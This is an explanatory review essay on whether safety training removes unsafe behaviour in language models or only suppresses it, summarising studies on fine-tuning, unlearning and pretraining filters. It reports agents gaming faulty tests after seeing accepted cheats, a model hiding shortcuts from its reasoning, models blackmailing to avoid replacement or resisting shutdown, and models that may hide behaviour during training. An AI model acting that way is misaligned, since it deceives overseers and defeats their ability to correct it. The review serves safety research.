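To test properly whether training can create new behaviour, researchers would first have to measure the starting model's behaviour across many kinds of prompt, including role-play, because a tendency absent from ordinary conversations may still belong to a character the model can play. They would then have to train the model using only its own answers. The new tendency would also have to appear in situations unlike those in training, since otherwise it might only be a learned response to certain prompts.

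Researchers could adapt the method that Zhang and colleagues used for stories by pretraining several small models on text that differs in whether writers never, rarely or fairly often admit their mistakes, and then rewarding every model for admitting its own. The models would need to be equally good at recognising mistakes, so that the experiment measured the disposition to admit them and not the skill of spotting them. If all the models learned to admit mistakes equally well, this disposition would not depend on standing variation in the pretraining text. If only those with enough earlier examples learned it, the comparison with breeding would apply to dispositions as well. Removing the disposition from the text would be the hard part, because a model can learn what honesty is from a story in which nobody admits a mistake.

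## What happens to unsafe behaviour that safety training has suppressed?

Unsafe behaviour usually remains possible after safety training suppresses it, and it can return in an unfamiliar situation or after more training. How easily it returns varies widely. In one study of models that use software tools, about 84% of the improvement in safety survived later training for helpfulness. In another study, models that rarely cheated when working alone nearly always cheated after they saw a teammate's cheat accepted.

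### Three outcomes that look the same

Suppose developers train three models until unsafe answers become very rare in ordinary tests. The first gives unsafe answers to 0.17% of prompts of every kind, the rate in the earlier worked example. The second has the same rate on ordinary prompts, but half its answers are unsafe in an unusual situation that training never covered. The third has lost the knowledge it would need to give a dangerous answer.

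A test of 100 ordinary prompts would most likely find nothing wrong with any of the models. But if each model were used in a million conversations and the unusual situation came up in 1% of them, the evenly safe model would give about 1,700 unsafe answers, the model with the blind spot about 6,700, and the model without the knowledge none.

| Outcome | In the situations used for training | In new situations | After further training |
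|---|---|---|---|
| The behaviour is rare everywhere | Rare | Rare | May become common again |
| The behaviour is rare only where trained | Rare | Sometimes common | May become common again |
| The ability is gone | Absent | Absent | Stays absent unless training supplies what is missing |

Reweighting a model's existing behaviours cannot remove an ability, because it never lowers any behaviour's probability to zero. For a disposition such as dishonesty, removing the ability is hardly feasible anyway, because a model that can write a convincing liar in a novel is able to lie. Developers can only hope to change when it lies.

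### Genetic variation that does not show

Unsafe behaviour that has become rare only in the situations covered by training resembles cryptic genetic variation, which is genetic differences that have little or no visible effect in a population's usual conditions but change a trait in a new environment. The pale variant that dark mainland mice might carry is similar, except that another gene hides its effect.

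In 1953 the biologist Conrad Waddington described an experiment on fruit flies, whose wings normally have short veins running crosswise. When he heated the pupae for a few hours, some of the adults lacked a crossvein. He bred from those flies, heated their offspring and repeated this for many generations. Eventually some flies lacked the vein even without being heated. Later attempts with inbred flies, which had almost no genetic variation, failed, so the heat had probably revealed existing genetic variants rather than created new ones.

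A threshold can explain this result. In the earlier 100-gene example, the mean score is 50 and the standard deviation is 5. Suppose that at normal temperatures a fly lacks the vein only if its score exceeds 75. About one fly in 3.5 million scores that high, so the population looks uniform and a breeder has nothing to select. If heat lowers the threshold to 58, about 5% of the flies lack the vein, and their average score is about 60. If their offspring inherit the full increase in average score, about one in 850 of them will lack the vein without any heat.

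Selection at normal temperatures could not have removed these variants, because they made no visible difference at those temperatures. A language model's environment is everything in its context, including the prompt, and the hidden variation is among its possible answers, some of which become likely only in certain situations. Safety training cannot directly penalise answers that never appear in the situations it uses.

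### Agents that cheat after seeing a cheat accepted

Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, changed the situation while keeping the weights fixed. AI agents (models that carry out tasks over several steps) had to solve programming problems with one faulty test that correct code failed. An agent could submit correct code anyway, report the fault, or cheat, against instructions, by writing code designed to pass the faulty test.

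When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. Vaid then let agents see a record of their teammates' code, with each submission marked as accepted or rejected. The share who cheated was 4% when the record contained only honest work and 94% when it contained an accepted cheat.

Those agents all ran on one OpenAI model, gpt-5.6-luna, but some other models reacted similarly. A single accepted cheat in the record raised cheating from 9% to 86% in gpt-4.1 and from 17% to 58% in gpt-5.6-terra. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat.

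Many agents could evidently cheat already and did so once it seemed acceptable. With no example to copy, 30 of 68 agents cheated when the instructions merely stated that code passing the visible tests is accepted, compared with 4 of 68 without that sentence. This makes it less likely that the experiment supplied an ability, by showing agents in the record how to cheat, and more likely that it revealed a disposition.

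Permission does not explain all of the cheating, because 34% of agents still cheated after seeing cheats that an AI reviewer had nearly always rejected. In that experiment, the example itself probably mattered, by showing agents a method or making cheating seem normal.

The tendency to cheat mostly stayed within the conversation. When agents went on to a new problem with an empty record, 70% cheated if they had already seen an accepted cheat, compared with 32% if their first record had also been empty. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's written notes, the figures were 39% and 32%. Waddington's flies changed permanently because he bred from the ones that reacted to heat. Similarly, if developers trained a new model on such a team's accepted work, cheating could become common even without the record.

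Vaid did not test the models as they were before safety training, so the experiments show that a low rate of cheating can hide a strong tendency to cheat, but not that safety training had suppressed that tendency. Every task was a programming problem with one faulty test, and the results varied between problems. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated on one problem, but all 3,055 agents followed the rule on a second. Even Claude's perfect record may not hold in other settings, since another team had found that an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than an OpenAI model did.

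### A thin layer over intact abilities

*What Makes and Breaks Safety Fine-tuning?* (Jain, Lubana and colleagues, 2024) examined what safety training changes inside models. The researchers trained small models on an artificial language in which the danger of a request depended on the combination of a task and an object. In English, for example, designing a bicycle and recounting the history of bombs are both harmless, but designing a bomb is not. After the models had learned to carry out requests, the researchers trained them to give an empty answer to the unsafe ones.

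One study compared supervised fine-tuning, direct preference optimisation and unlearning, which here meant rewarding the safe answer and penalising the unsafe one. All three changed the weights slightly, and the changes mainly affected how the model handled unsafe requests.

Training can suppress unsafe behaviour by changing what one part of a model passes on to later parts. Suppose this part receives two numbers and passes on the first. A safe request produces (1, 0) and an unsafe request produces (1, 1), so the part passes on a 1 for both, and the model carries out both. Training then changes the rule to the first number minus the second. The part still passes on a 1 for the safe request, but it passes on a 0 for the unsafe one, so the later parts have no signal to act on.

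Those later parts are still intact. If an unsafe request in an unfamiliar form produces (1, 0.1), it passes on 0.9 and the model carries it out almost as before. Jain and colleagues found something similar with requests written to get around the safety training. These requests produced internal activity closer to that of safe requests, so the model processed them as if they were safe.

They repeated some of the measurements on two Llama chat models and again found that safe and unsafe requests formed separate clusters. But their artificial task may have favoured small changes to the model, because the models had to learn only one empty answer. A model that learns to explain a danger and suggest an alternative might need larger changes.

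In November 2026, Barez, Wu and colleagues warned in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a review of research on the internal workings of models, that unlearning after pretraining may suppress a behaviour without removing the knowledge behind it. Models did not acquire that knowledge when their developers had filtered it out of the pretraining text.

Barez and colleagues also point out that a model's behaviour and its internal mechanisms can change at different times. When researchers train small networks on a certain kind of arithmetic, the networks gradually develop a general method while still relying on memorised answers. Their scores on new problems jump only later. A network can therefore develop much of an ability before its test scores show it.

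Statistics can help estimate the risk of a behaviour that is rare on every kind of query. The review describes a method that uses the highest probabilities of a harmful answer in a small sample of queries to estimate the risk across up to about 1,000 times as many. This works only if the sample resembles later use, so a sample of ordinary queries would still miss harmful behaviour that appears only on unusual ones.

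### Does further training bring the old behaviour back?

Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Resist Alignment*, argue that models tend to return towards their pretrained behaviour, and they call this elasticity. They compare it to two springs joined end to end. When someone pulls on the springs, both feel the same force, but the stiffer one stretches less. In their theory the amount of data corresponds to stiffness, so that after a small disturbance

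amount of data × change in fit

is about the same for each dataset. If pretraining used 1,000 times as much text as alignment, further training that disturbed the model would damage its fit to the alignment data about 1,000 times as much as its fit to the pretraining text. The derivation treats the model as if it had learned from all the data together, whereas real training happens in stages.

In one experiment, two small models, Gemma-2B and Llama2-7B, were trained to continue film reviews positively, using between 1,000 and 10,000 examples, and then trained on negative reviews. The models with more positive training started with higher scores, but their scores fell faster and ended lower. The same happened when models were trained on safe replies and then on unsafe ones. In further tests, the initial fall was faster in larger models and in models with more pretraining.

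Imitation alone could produce the faster fall, without any special tendency to return. In the earlier example with one adjustable number, imitation changes that number more when the target answer is rarer, so a more positive model would change faster. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026), which builds on the elasticity account, similarly links the return to training examples that differ most from what the aligned model would predict.

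However, two models that follow the same rule along a single line can only draw closer together, and neither can overtake the other. The lower final scores are therefore better evidence for elasticity than the faster fall.

A further test is less convincing. Ji and colleagues saved three successive versions of a model during fine-tuning, then trained earlier versions on later versions' answers, and later versions on earlier versions' answers. Training later versions on earlier answers gave a lower training error in all 27 comparisons. But training error also depends on how predictable the target answers are, and the difference was sometimes tiny, such as 0.1719 against 0.1721.

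In the film-review and safety experiments, the trait moved back because researchers reversed the direction of training, much as breeders reversed selection in maize. The quick response shows that the old behaviour was still available, but not that it would return by itself.

Developers more often train a safe model for something else, such as being more helpful. Plaut (2026) found in *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents* that most of the safety training survived this, despite expecting much of it to be undone. The experiments used 144 tasks with simulated tools. In one, a user asks for a larger dose of a diabetes drug for a patient but does not give the amount. A safe agent checks or asks rather than guessing. Another model scored each attempt from 0 to 3 for safety and separately for helpfulness.

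All four models in the experiment started out unsafe on these tasks, usually because they acted at the first opportunity. Plaut therefore trained them for safety first and for helpfulness afterwards, using direct preference optimisation both times, and tested them on tasks they had not trained on. The persistence of safety is

(safety after both − safety after helpfulness training only) / (safety after safety training only − safety after helpfulness training only)

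If these three scores were 2.34, 1.5 and 2.5, persistence would be (2.34 − 1.5)/(2.5 − 1.5) = 0.84. A value of 1 means helpfulness training undid none of the safety gains, and 0 means it undid all of them. Plaut also reversed the order of training to see whether helpfulness would persist through safety training. In the table, β sets the penalty for moving away from the starting model, so 0.05 allows larger changes than 0.1.

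| Model | Safety persistence, β = 0.05 | Safety persistence, β = 0.1 | Helpfulness persistence, β = 0.05 | Helpfulness persistence, β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.93 | 0.89 | −0.10 | −0.21 |
| Mistral NeMo 12B | 0.79 | 0.64 | 0.24 | 0.27 |
| Phi 4 | 0.76 | 0.78 | 0.40 | 0.08 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.88 | 1.05 | −0.12 | 0.01 |
| Average | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.11 | 0.04 |

The effects of safety training thus largely persisted through later helpfulness training, but little of the effect of helpfulness training remained after later safety training. Weak helpfulness training could also explain both results, since it would not damage safety and would leave little to preserve. Plaut doubts this explanation but has not ruled it out.

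Lande's equation offers another possible reason. In the training data, helpfulness and safety scores were almost unrelated (R² = 0.01), so selecting for helpfulness should have little effect on safety. By the same reasoning, safety training should not have reduced helpfulness, but it did. Across all the trained models, changes in the two scores were strongly negatively correlated (R² = 0.77). The training data came from 27 models, and the two traits may be related differently within any one model's answers.

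Plaut's results contrast less with those of Ji and colleagues than it first appears, because Ji and colleagues trained models directly against the behaviour they had just taught, whereas Plaut's second round selected a different trait. Plaut's evidence shows that later training need not undo safety training, but it comes from one set of tasks, one training method and four fairly small models, so it cannot show that safety training generally persists.

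### How the choice of test changes the verdict

Earlier studies found that fine-tuning chatbots even on harmless material can make them less safe. Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) show in *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* how much such findings depend on the test. They fine-tuned four small chat models on harmless data such as school mathematics problems and science questions, then gave the models 1,840 unsafe prompts from established test sets. One automatic judge looked for harmful content in the answers, and another decided whether the model had complied with the request.

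After training on mathematics, Llama-8B gave fewer harmful answers than before on one test set and more on another. A researcher who used only one set could have concluded that the training improved safety or damaged it, depending on the set.

The choice of training data could also mislead the judge. It rated 27% of Qwen-4B's answers to the unsafe prompts as harmful before fine-tuning, 8% after training on mathematics, and 49% after training on multiple-choice science questions. The 49% figure overstates the harm. The model had mostly learned to answer with a single letter, even when asked for something dangerous, and the judge marked many of these letters as unsafe although a reply of "C" gives the user no harmful information.

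The two judges also measured different things: one measured compliance and the other harmfulness. Models generally complied with more requests than they answered harmfully, because a model can answer a dangerous question safely, for instance by explaining the risks. As Llama-1B was trained on general instructions, it complied more often but gave harmful answers less often. A test that counts every answer other than a refusal as unsafe would have shown a decline in safety.

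Harmful answers generally became more common during the first one or two passes through the training data, then less common. By the end, both 8-billion-weight models were roughly as safe as at the start. Vishnubhotla and colleagues do not know why safety recovered.

These results weaken the claim that harmless fine-tuning reliably destroys safety, but they do not show that the models are safe in unfamiliar situations. The tests used single prompts, so they could not have detected a tendency that appears only when an agent sees how its teammates behaved.

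### Shortcuts that a model stops mentioning

Developers can also look for unsafe behaviour in a model's written reasoning, but training can make this evidence less reliable. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a Google training run in which a penalty for shortcuts, or ways of earning the reward without doing the task properly, accidentally applied to the reasoning too.

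Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), found that terms related to shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning during training, but signs of shortcuts in its solutions became 26% more frequent. The share of shortcuts that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

As a rough illustration, suppose the model took 100 shortcuts at the start and 126 in the same number of tasks at the end. The shortcuts it took silently would have risen from about 11 to 46, while those it mentioned would have fallen only from about 89 to 80. Someone who counted only the shortcut terms would have thought the problem was mostly solved.

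Selection on standing variation can explain why the model increasingly took shortcuts without mentioning them. Before the penalty had any effect, the model already left about one in nine of its shortcuts unmentioned. If mentioned and unmentioned shortcuts otherwise earned the same reward, a penalty on mentioning them would favour the unmentioned ones. The ratio of unmentioned to mentioned shortcuts rose about 4.5-fold, a change that a reward difference of 1.5β would produce under the earlier reward formula.

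In a comparable run where the penalty was calculated without access to the reasoning, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant, which supports this explanation. The comparison covers only mentions of shortcuts, not the shortcuts themselves, so the penalty may not have caused the 26% increase. The run was also small and not part of any released model. Google gives the case as an example of why it does not penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

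## What would remove an unsafe behaviour, and when is retraining needed?

Developers can keep specialised knowledge out of a model fairly durably by excluding it from the pretraining text. No experiment has yet removed a general disposition such as deceit, although training can make it rarer. Retraining from scratch is clearly worthwhile only when a model must lack some dangerous knowledge even after other people have modified it. In most other cases, developers can improve the training that follows pretraining, or return to a late stage of pretraining and add text that shows better behaviour.

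### Why lasting removal starts at the source

In the earlier worked example, rewarding safe answers divided the odds of an unsafe answer by about 148 and lowered its probability from 20% to 0.17%. If someone then rewards unsafe answers just as strongly, the odds rise by the same factor and the probability returns to 20%. If a change to the pretraining text had instead lowered the starting probability to one in a billion, rewarding unsafe answers that strongly would raise it only to about one in 6.7 million.

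Selection alone would then be very unlikely to bring the behaviour back. Text from outside could still reintroduce it, just as animals from another herd can reintroduce a variant that a breeder has lost. The removal therefore lasts longer when an attacker needs more text or when that text is harder to get.

Good dispositions raise the opposite problem, because if one never appears during training, developers have to supply it before they can reward it. Both conclusions are inferences from the breeding comparison, and researchers ran the relevant experiments for other purposes.

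### Keeping dangerous knowledge out of pretraining

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) ran the most thorough test of removal in *Deep Ignorance*. They pretrained several 6.9-billion-weight models from scratch, some on ordinary text and others on text without material related to biological threats.

The filter first flagged any document that contained at least two terms from a list of technical terms. Both versions of the filter dropped every flagged document from the main pretraining text, about 8% of the total. In a shorter final phase, the stricter version did the same, while the other passed flagged documents to a small classifier and dropped only about 5% of the text. Running the classifier took less than 1% of the computing used for training.

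The researchers tested the models' knowledge with a public multiple-choice test on subjects related to biological weapons. Always choosing the longest answer scored 46% on this test, compared with 25% for random guessing, so they made two new versions. The first left out questions that other models could answer from the choices alone, and the second scored each choice separately. The filtered models did no better than chance on the second version. Their abilities outside biology did not noticeably suffer.

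The researchers then tried to restore the knowledge by fine-tuning the models on about 300 million tokens of relevant scientific text over 10,000 steps. The filtered models remained substantially resistant throughout. Attackers had typically undone earlier safeguards, added after pretraining, within a few hundred steps.

Fine-tuning on harmless encyclopedia articles did not restore the knowledge either, but it quickly undid circuit breaking, a method that scrambles a trained model's internal activity on dangerous subjects.

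In absolute terms, 10,000 steps is not much protection, because the attack took only about 17 hours on two processors. Good training text may be harder to obtain than computing time. The biology test and its related datasets cost more than $200,000 to create, and genuinely dangerous material would probably require rarer expertise. Nobody yet knows how much of this material an attacker would need.

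Filtering also does not stop a model from using information in its prompt. When the researchers supplied the abstract of a biology paper along with a question about it, filtered and ordinary models both answered well. Circuit breaking stopped models from using the abstract in this way, but no defence tested held against fine-tuning combined with an abstract in the prompt. A company that keeps its weights private could make use of this weakness by letting the model consult a database of sensitive knowledge only when it serves trusted users.

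Adding false information worked less well than leaving out true information. O'Brien and colleagues mixed deliberately wrong biology into the final phase of training, and this often raised the filtered models' test scores. They suspect the false text still familiarised the models with the subject's concepts, which helped them guess.

Filters also vary in how much they remove. In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) removed information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from a model's pretraining data. The model's margin over random guessing on a test of harmful capabilities fell by 33%, leaving about two thirds of it.

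### Why deceit is harder to filter out than virology

O'Brien and colleagues also examined models that another team had pretrained on text filtered to remove toxic and harmful material in general. These models were not consistently harder to corrupt by fine-tuning than unfiltered ones. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that the results differ because some behaviours need more precise information than others. A model cannot easily infer the details of a laboratory procedure, which appear in only a few documents, but it needs no special facts to be rude or to comply with a harmful request.

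Deceit is even harder to filter out, because a model can learn about it from detective novels, court reports and any story in which one character knows something that another does not. A filter that caught all of this would remove much of what a model needs to understand people and recognise lies.

Filtering may still make a bad disposition rarer. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, pretrained one model on ordinary data and another of the same size on data with most text about AI removed. They then described situations in which an AI could either behave well or do something like resist being shut down, and asked each model to choose. The ordinary model made the bad choice 45% of the time and the filtered model 31%.

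Choosing at random between two options would give 50%, so the ordinary model's 45% may reflect confusion as much as any preference for misbehaving. The filtered model's 31% is harder to explain by chance. That model was trained on very little text about AI but still made the bad choice this often, as one might expect if it had also learned about such choices from text about people.

*Position* (2026) recommends treating limits on what a model can do as a separate goal from alignment, which concerns what it should do in a given context. It recommends combining controls on the training text, the weights and the model in use, because each kind fails in its own ways. The distinction between the two goals matters here because filtering has worked much better for limiting what models know than for changing their dispositions.

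Another approach keeps the knowledge but isolates it. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) describes how to direct dangerous knowledge during pretraining into separate modules that developers can later switch off. Anthropic has not tested this method on its largest models, and cautions that some abilities may be too entangled with general knowledge for either modules or filters to separate.

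### Unlearning and the knowledge it leaves behind

Removing knowledge from a finished model would be much cheaper than pretraining a new one. Shang, Zhang and colleagues tested how well the removal lasts in *Can Native Safety Travel?* (October 2026). They applied a common unlearning method to a model with 7 billion weights, then fine-tuned it on school mathematics problems. For comparison, they fine-tuned one of the filtered models from *Deep Ignorance* on the same problems.

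They also tried distillation, which trains a student model to match a teacher's probabilities. The teacher was the filtered model, and the student was another copy of the model that already had the knowledge.

| Model | Biology score before mathematics training | Biology score after |
|---|---|---|
| Filtered during pretraining | 24.6% | 25.2% |
| Unlearned after training | 28.1% | 36.3% |
| Distilled from the filtered model | 31.3% | 32.0% |

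Guessing would score about 25%. School mathematics teaches no virology, so the unlearned model had probably kept knowledge that it no longer showed. The filtered model barely changed, which makes it less likely that the mathematics training just improved test-taking. Testing only before the mathematics training would have favoured the unlearned model over the distilled one, even though the unlearned model's knowledge was about to return.

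The distilled student is evidence against the idea that lasting removal requires a new pretraining run, because it started with the knowledge yet recovered little of it. But its score was still above chance, and Shang and colleagues tested it only with mathematics, whereas the filtered models had withstood 10,000 steps of training on biology. Distillation may have made the knowledge harder to recover without removing it. It also left the student worse at mathematics than the unlearned model, with 18% of problems solved compared with 32%.

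### Does safety learned in pretraining last longer?

Safety Pretraining changes the pretraining data by rewriting unsafe text as well as removing it. To train SafeLM, a model with 1.7 billion weights, it rephrased moderately unsafe web pages to add safe context. It turned the worst pages into educational articles and into conversations in which a harmful request is refused. The training data therefore presented harmful subjects together with examples of how to handle them.

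Shang and colleagues compared SafeLM with an ordinary model of the same size. They gave both models the same safety post-training, then fine-tuned them on mathematics. They also used SafeLM to teach copies of the ordinary model. In one version, the student learned from answers SafeLM wrote. In another, the student wrote its own answers and learned from SafeLM's probabilities for each next token. A third version used the second method with a teacher that had only ordinary pretraining and safety post-training.

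| How the model learned safety | Harmful answers before mathematics training | Harmful answers after | Average ability score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety pretraining | 0.2% | 0.8% | 27% |
| Safety post-training only | 2.6% | 14.2% | 48% |
| SafeLM's written answers | 0.3% | 15.5% | 47% |
| SafeLM's corrections to the student's answers | 0.2% | 5.2% | 48% |
| An ordinary teacher's corrections to the student's answers | 1.8% | 15.8% | 48% |

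The effects of safety pretraining lasted best, but SafeLM was a weak model in other respects, solving only 5% of the mathematics problems compared with 32% for the ordinary model. A model this weak might give fewer harmful answers partly because it gives fewer competent answers of any kind. That cannot be the whole explanation, because the student that received SafeLM's corrections kept its abilities and was still safer than the other students.

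A student model trained on SafeLM's written answers looked very safe at first, but the effect did not last. Good answers from another source may show a student how to begin safely, but not what to do when its own answer starts to go wrong. Corrections to the student's own answers cover those cases. Giving a model a good disposition may therefore depend on where it receives the new information, as well as on what the information is.

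The corrections also helped larger models from another family. After mathematics training, the rate of harmful answers was 11.6% instead of 18.7% in a model with 3 billion weights, and 11.9% instead of 16.7% in one with 8 billion. However, when at least a fifth of the later training examples were harmful, the 1.7-billion-weight student did no better than a model with safety post-training alone. Its teacher, SafeLM, remained much safer, so the student had inherited only part of SafeLM's resistance. All these results depend on a single safety-pretrained teacher.

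### Adding text about well-behaved AI

Developers can also add good examples to pretraining without rewriting the rest of the text. Tice and colleagues generated millions of documents, including news articles, stories and research papers, in which an AI faces a high-stakes choice and behaves well. These made up about 1% of the training text. The rate of bad choices fell from 45% to 9%, a much larger drop than filtering produced. It also fell from 40% to 6% on questions the researchers had not used to generate documents.

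The improvement persisted after post-training. When instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained with the added documents made the bad choice 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the ordinary model. The added documents lowered average scores on seven ability tests by two to four percentage points. They did not prevent emergent misalignment when the researchers later trained the model on narrowly harmful examples.

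Documents about badly behaved AI raised the rate of bad choices to 51% before post-training, but afterwards that model behaved better than the ordinary one. This may be because early exposure to bad behaviour makes the behaviour easier for later training to target, which would fit the breeding comparison.

In March 2026, OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* described a less encouraging test. Midtraining comes between pretraining and post-training. The researchers midtrained a model about the size of OpenAI's o4-mini on 230,000 of Tice and colleagues' documents, showing either good or bad AI behaviour, and then trained it to reason about mathematics and code. The type of document still affected the model's answers to questions like those in the documents, but it mostly made no consistent difference in realistic conversations. When the model worked as an agent, the average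 effect disappeared.

This post-training included no safety training, so it wasn't designed to select the disposition that the documents had supplied. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) combined document training with safety training. They trained Anthropic's models on documents about the company's written principles and on stories about admirable AI characters. In a fictional test where a model could blackmail someone to avoid being replaced, the blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%. In a related experiment, models trained on documents about the principles kept their advantage through reinforcement learning that targeted harmlessness. The documents also differed from OpenAI's, so the later safety training may not be the only reason for the better result.

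Anthropic found a similar benefit from teaching models about the intended rules before fine-tuning them on examples. Doing both outperformed fine-tuning alone at every dataset size tested, from 1,250 to 80,000 examples.

### Examples, reasons and conflicting evidence

Kutasov and colleagues also show that selecting good answers may not be enough. They generated about 10,000 conversations in which a model had an opportunity to misbehave, and kept only those in which it did not misbehave. Training on these conversations lowered the average rate of misbehaviour in similar tests only from 22% to 15%.

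The researchers then generated answers with extra instructions, such as to act openly and respect established rules, and removed the instructions before training. These answers more often explained why misbehaving would be wrong, and training on them lowered the rate of misbehaviour to about 3%. The instructions acted like the heat in Waddington's fruit-fly experiment. They brought out a disposition, and training then made it common even without the instructions.

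Training on only 3 million tokens of conversations in which users asked for advice on ethical dilemmas worked about as well. These conversations looked much less like the test, so the result is better evidence of a broad change. But the rate was 19% when the researchers skipped a final step in which a model rewrote each answer to fit Anthropic's principles, so the quality of the supplied answers mattered a great deal.

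Training a model on descriptions of a behaviour can sometimes teach it that behaviour without any examples. Marks and colleagues report an experiment in which researchers trained a model on many statements saying that an AI called Pangolin responds in German. When told to act as Pangolin, the model responded in German, although it had seen no demonstrations.

More complex behaviour is harder to supply in this way, as Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) found in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, using models of up to 110 billion weights. They invented a world in which an AI assigns crews to trading ships, either by following a charter of fair rules or by choosing the cheapest crew. They midtrained the largest model on 190 million tokens about the charter, then fine-tuned it on 8,192 examples in which both approaches gave the same answer. When the two approaches later conflicted, the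 model followed the charter 90% of the time.

The researchers then replaced 164 of those examples, or 2%, with ones that favoured the cheapest crew over the charter. The model now followed the charter only 13% of the time. It still endorsed the charter in conversation about as often as before, so asking about its values would not have revealed the change.

It is less strange that 2% of the examples had this effect when the other 98% gave no reason to prefer either motive. As a rough illustration, suppose the model begins with odds of 9 to 1 in favour of the charter, and a character who seeks profit is twice as likely to produce each conflicting example as one who follows the charter. Four such examples would change the odds to 16 to 9 against the charter. A large supply of good text may therefore do little if later training consistently rewards something else.

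Baines and colleagues also tested two rules that appeared in the midtraining documents but not in the fine-tuning examples. Midtraining raised the largest model's success on these rules from 19% to 53%, and a smaller model's from 26% to 37%. The gains shrank when the documents described the rules without demonstrating them. With an invented version of Python, models followed the rules missing from the fine-tuning examples less often after fine-tuning than before. Most of these experiments used a single training run, but they suggest that developers should demonstrate any rule that matters.

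Developers do not always have to supply a disposition before rewarding it. In *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) rewarded beneficial traits in realistic scenarios and found improvements across dozens of tests, including in areas the training did not cover. One would expect this result if the starting model already showed those traits often enough for training to reward them.

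### Choosing between more training and retraining

The table combines these findings with the earlier ones. The choice of response in each row is an inference, and the last column gives its experimental support. A checkpoint is a saved copy of a model from an earlier point in training.

| Problem | What identifies it | Response | Experimental support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good answers exist but training rarely samples them | A much larger sample contains answers with higher rewards | Sample more widely, or add base-model answers to restore variety | Weak: adding base-model answers restarted one stalled run |
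| The judge misses the difference between good and bad answers | A better judge scores the same answers differently | Replace the judge | Some: changing the judge reversed one run |
| The good behaviour is missing | Large samples from many kinds of prompt contain none of it | Add demonstrations with reasons, then reward the behaviour | Good for skills, limited for dispositions |
| A wanted trait and an unwanted one occur together | The unwanted trait rises with reward among answers to the same prompt | Change the reward or the prompts to separate them, as in inoculation prompting | Good, but from a few narrow experiments |
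| Unsafe behaviour survives in situations that training left out | It is rare in ordinary tests but common in unfamiliar ones | Train in more varied situations | Some: modest improvement in Anthropic's tests |
| The model falls back on poor expectations about AI | It behaves worse when the AI in a test has an unfamiliar name | Return to a late checkpoint, add text about well-behaved AI and repeat post-training | Mixed: large gains in some tests, none in others |
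| Dangerous knowledge remains | It returns after brief fine-tuning on harmless text | Filter the text and pretrain from scratch | Good for biology in fairly small models |
| A general unsafe disposition remains possible | Unsafe answers still appear occasionally in many situations | Keep it rare and monitor the model, since no known method removes it | None for removal |

Two of the rows draw on further results from Kutasov and colleagues. In one test, Claude Sonnet 4 sabotaged research more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude, which suggests that its safety training was partly tied to the Claude character. When they added descriptions of software tools to safety-training conversations and made the system prompts more varied, the model's behaviour as an agent improved faster, even though it never needed the tools. When they compared judges for filtering answers,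 a poorly calibrated preference model worked even less well than a model told exactly what to look for.

The observations in the table may also be misleading if a model recognises that it is in training and withholds a behaviour to avoid being changed. Barez and colleagues warn that standard safety training is not robust to this form of deception.

Most of the responses start from the existing model, so developers can try them before paying for retraining. Returning to a late checkpoint costs more but is far cheaper than starting again. Tice and colleagues got most of the benefit of their documents by using them in a final stage of 1 billion tokens, half of which came from the new documents. After post-training, that model made the bad choice 15.2% of the time, compared with 13.2% for a model trained with the documents throughout more than 500 billion tokens.

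A complete run for one of these 6.9-billion-weight models took about 20,000 processor-hours, and the largest commercial models need far more. That much computation is easiest to justify for dangerous knowledge in a model whose weights anyone can download, because its developers cannot monitor how people use it or withdraw the copies. A company that keeps its weights private can also filter requests and answers, so it may be able to wait until it pretrains its next planned model.
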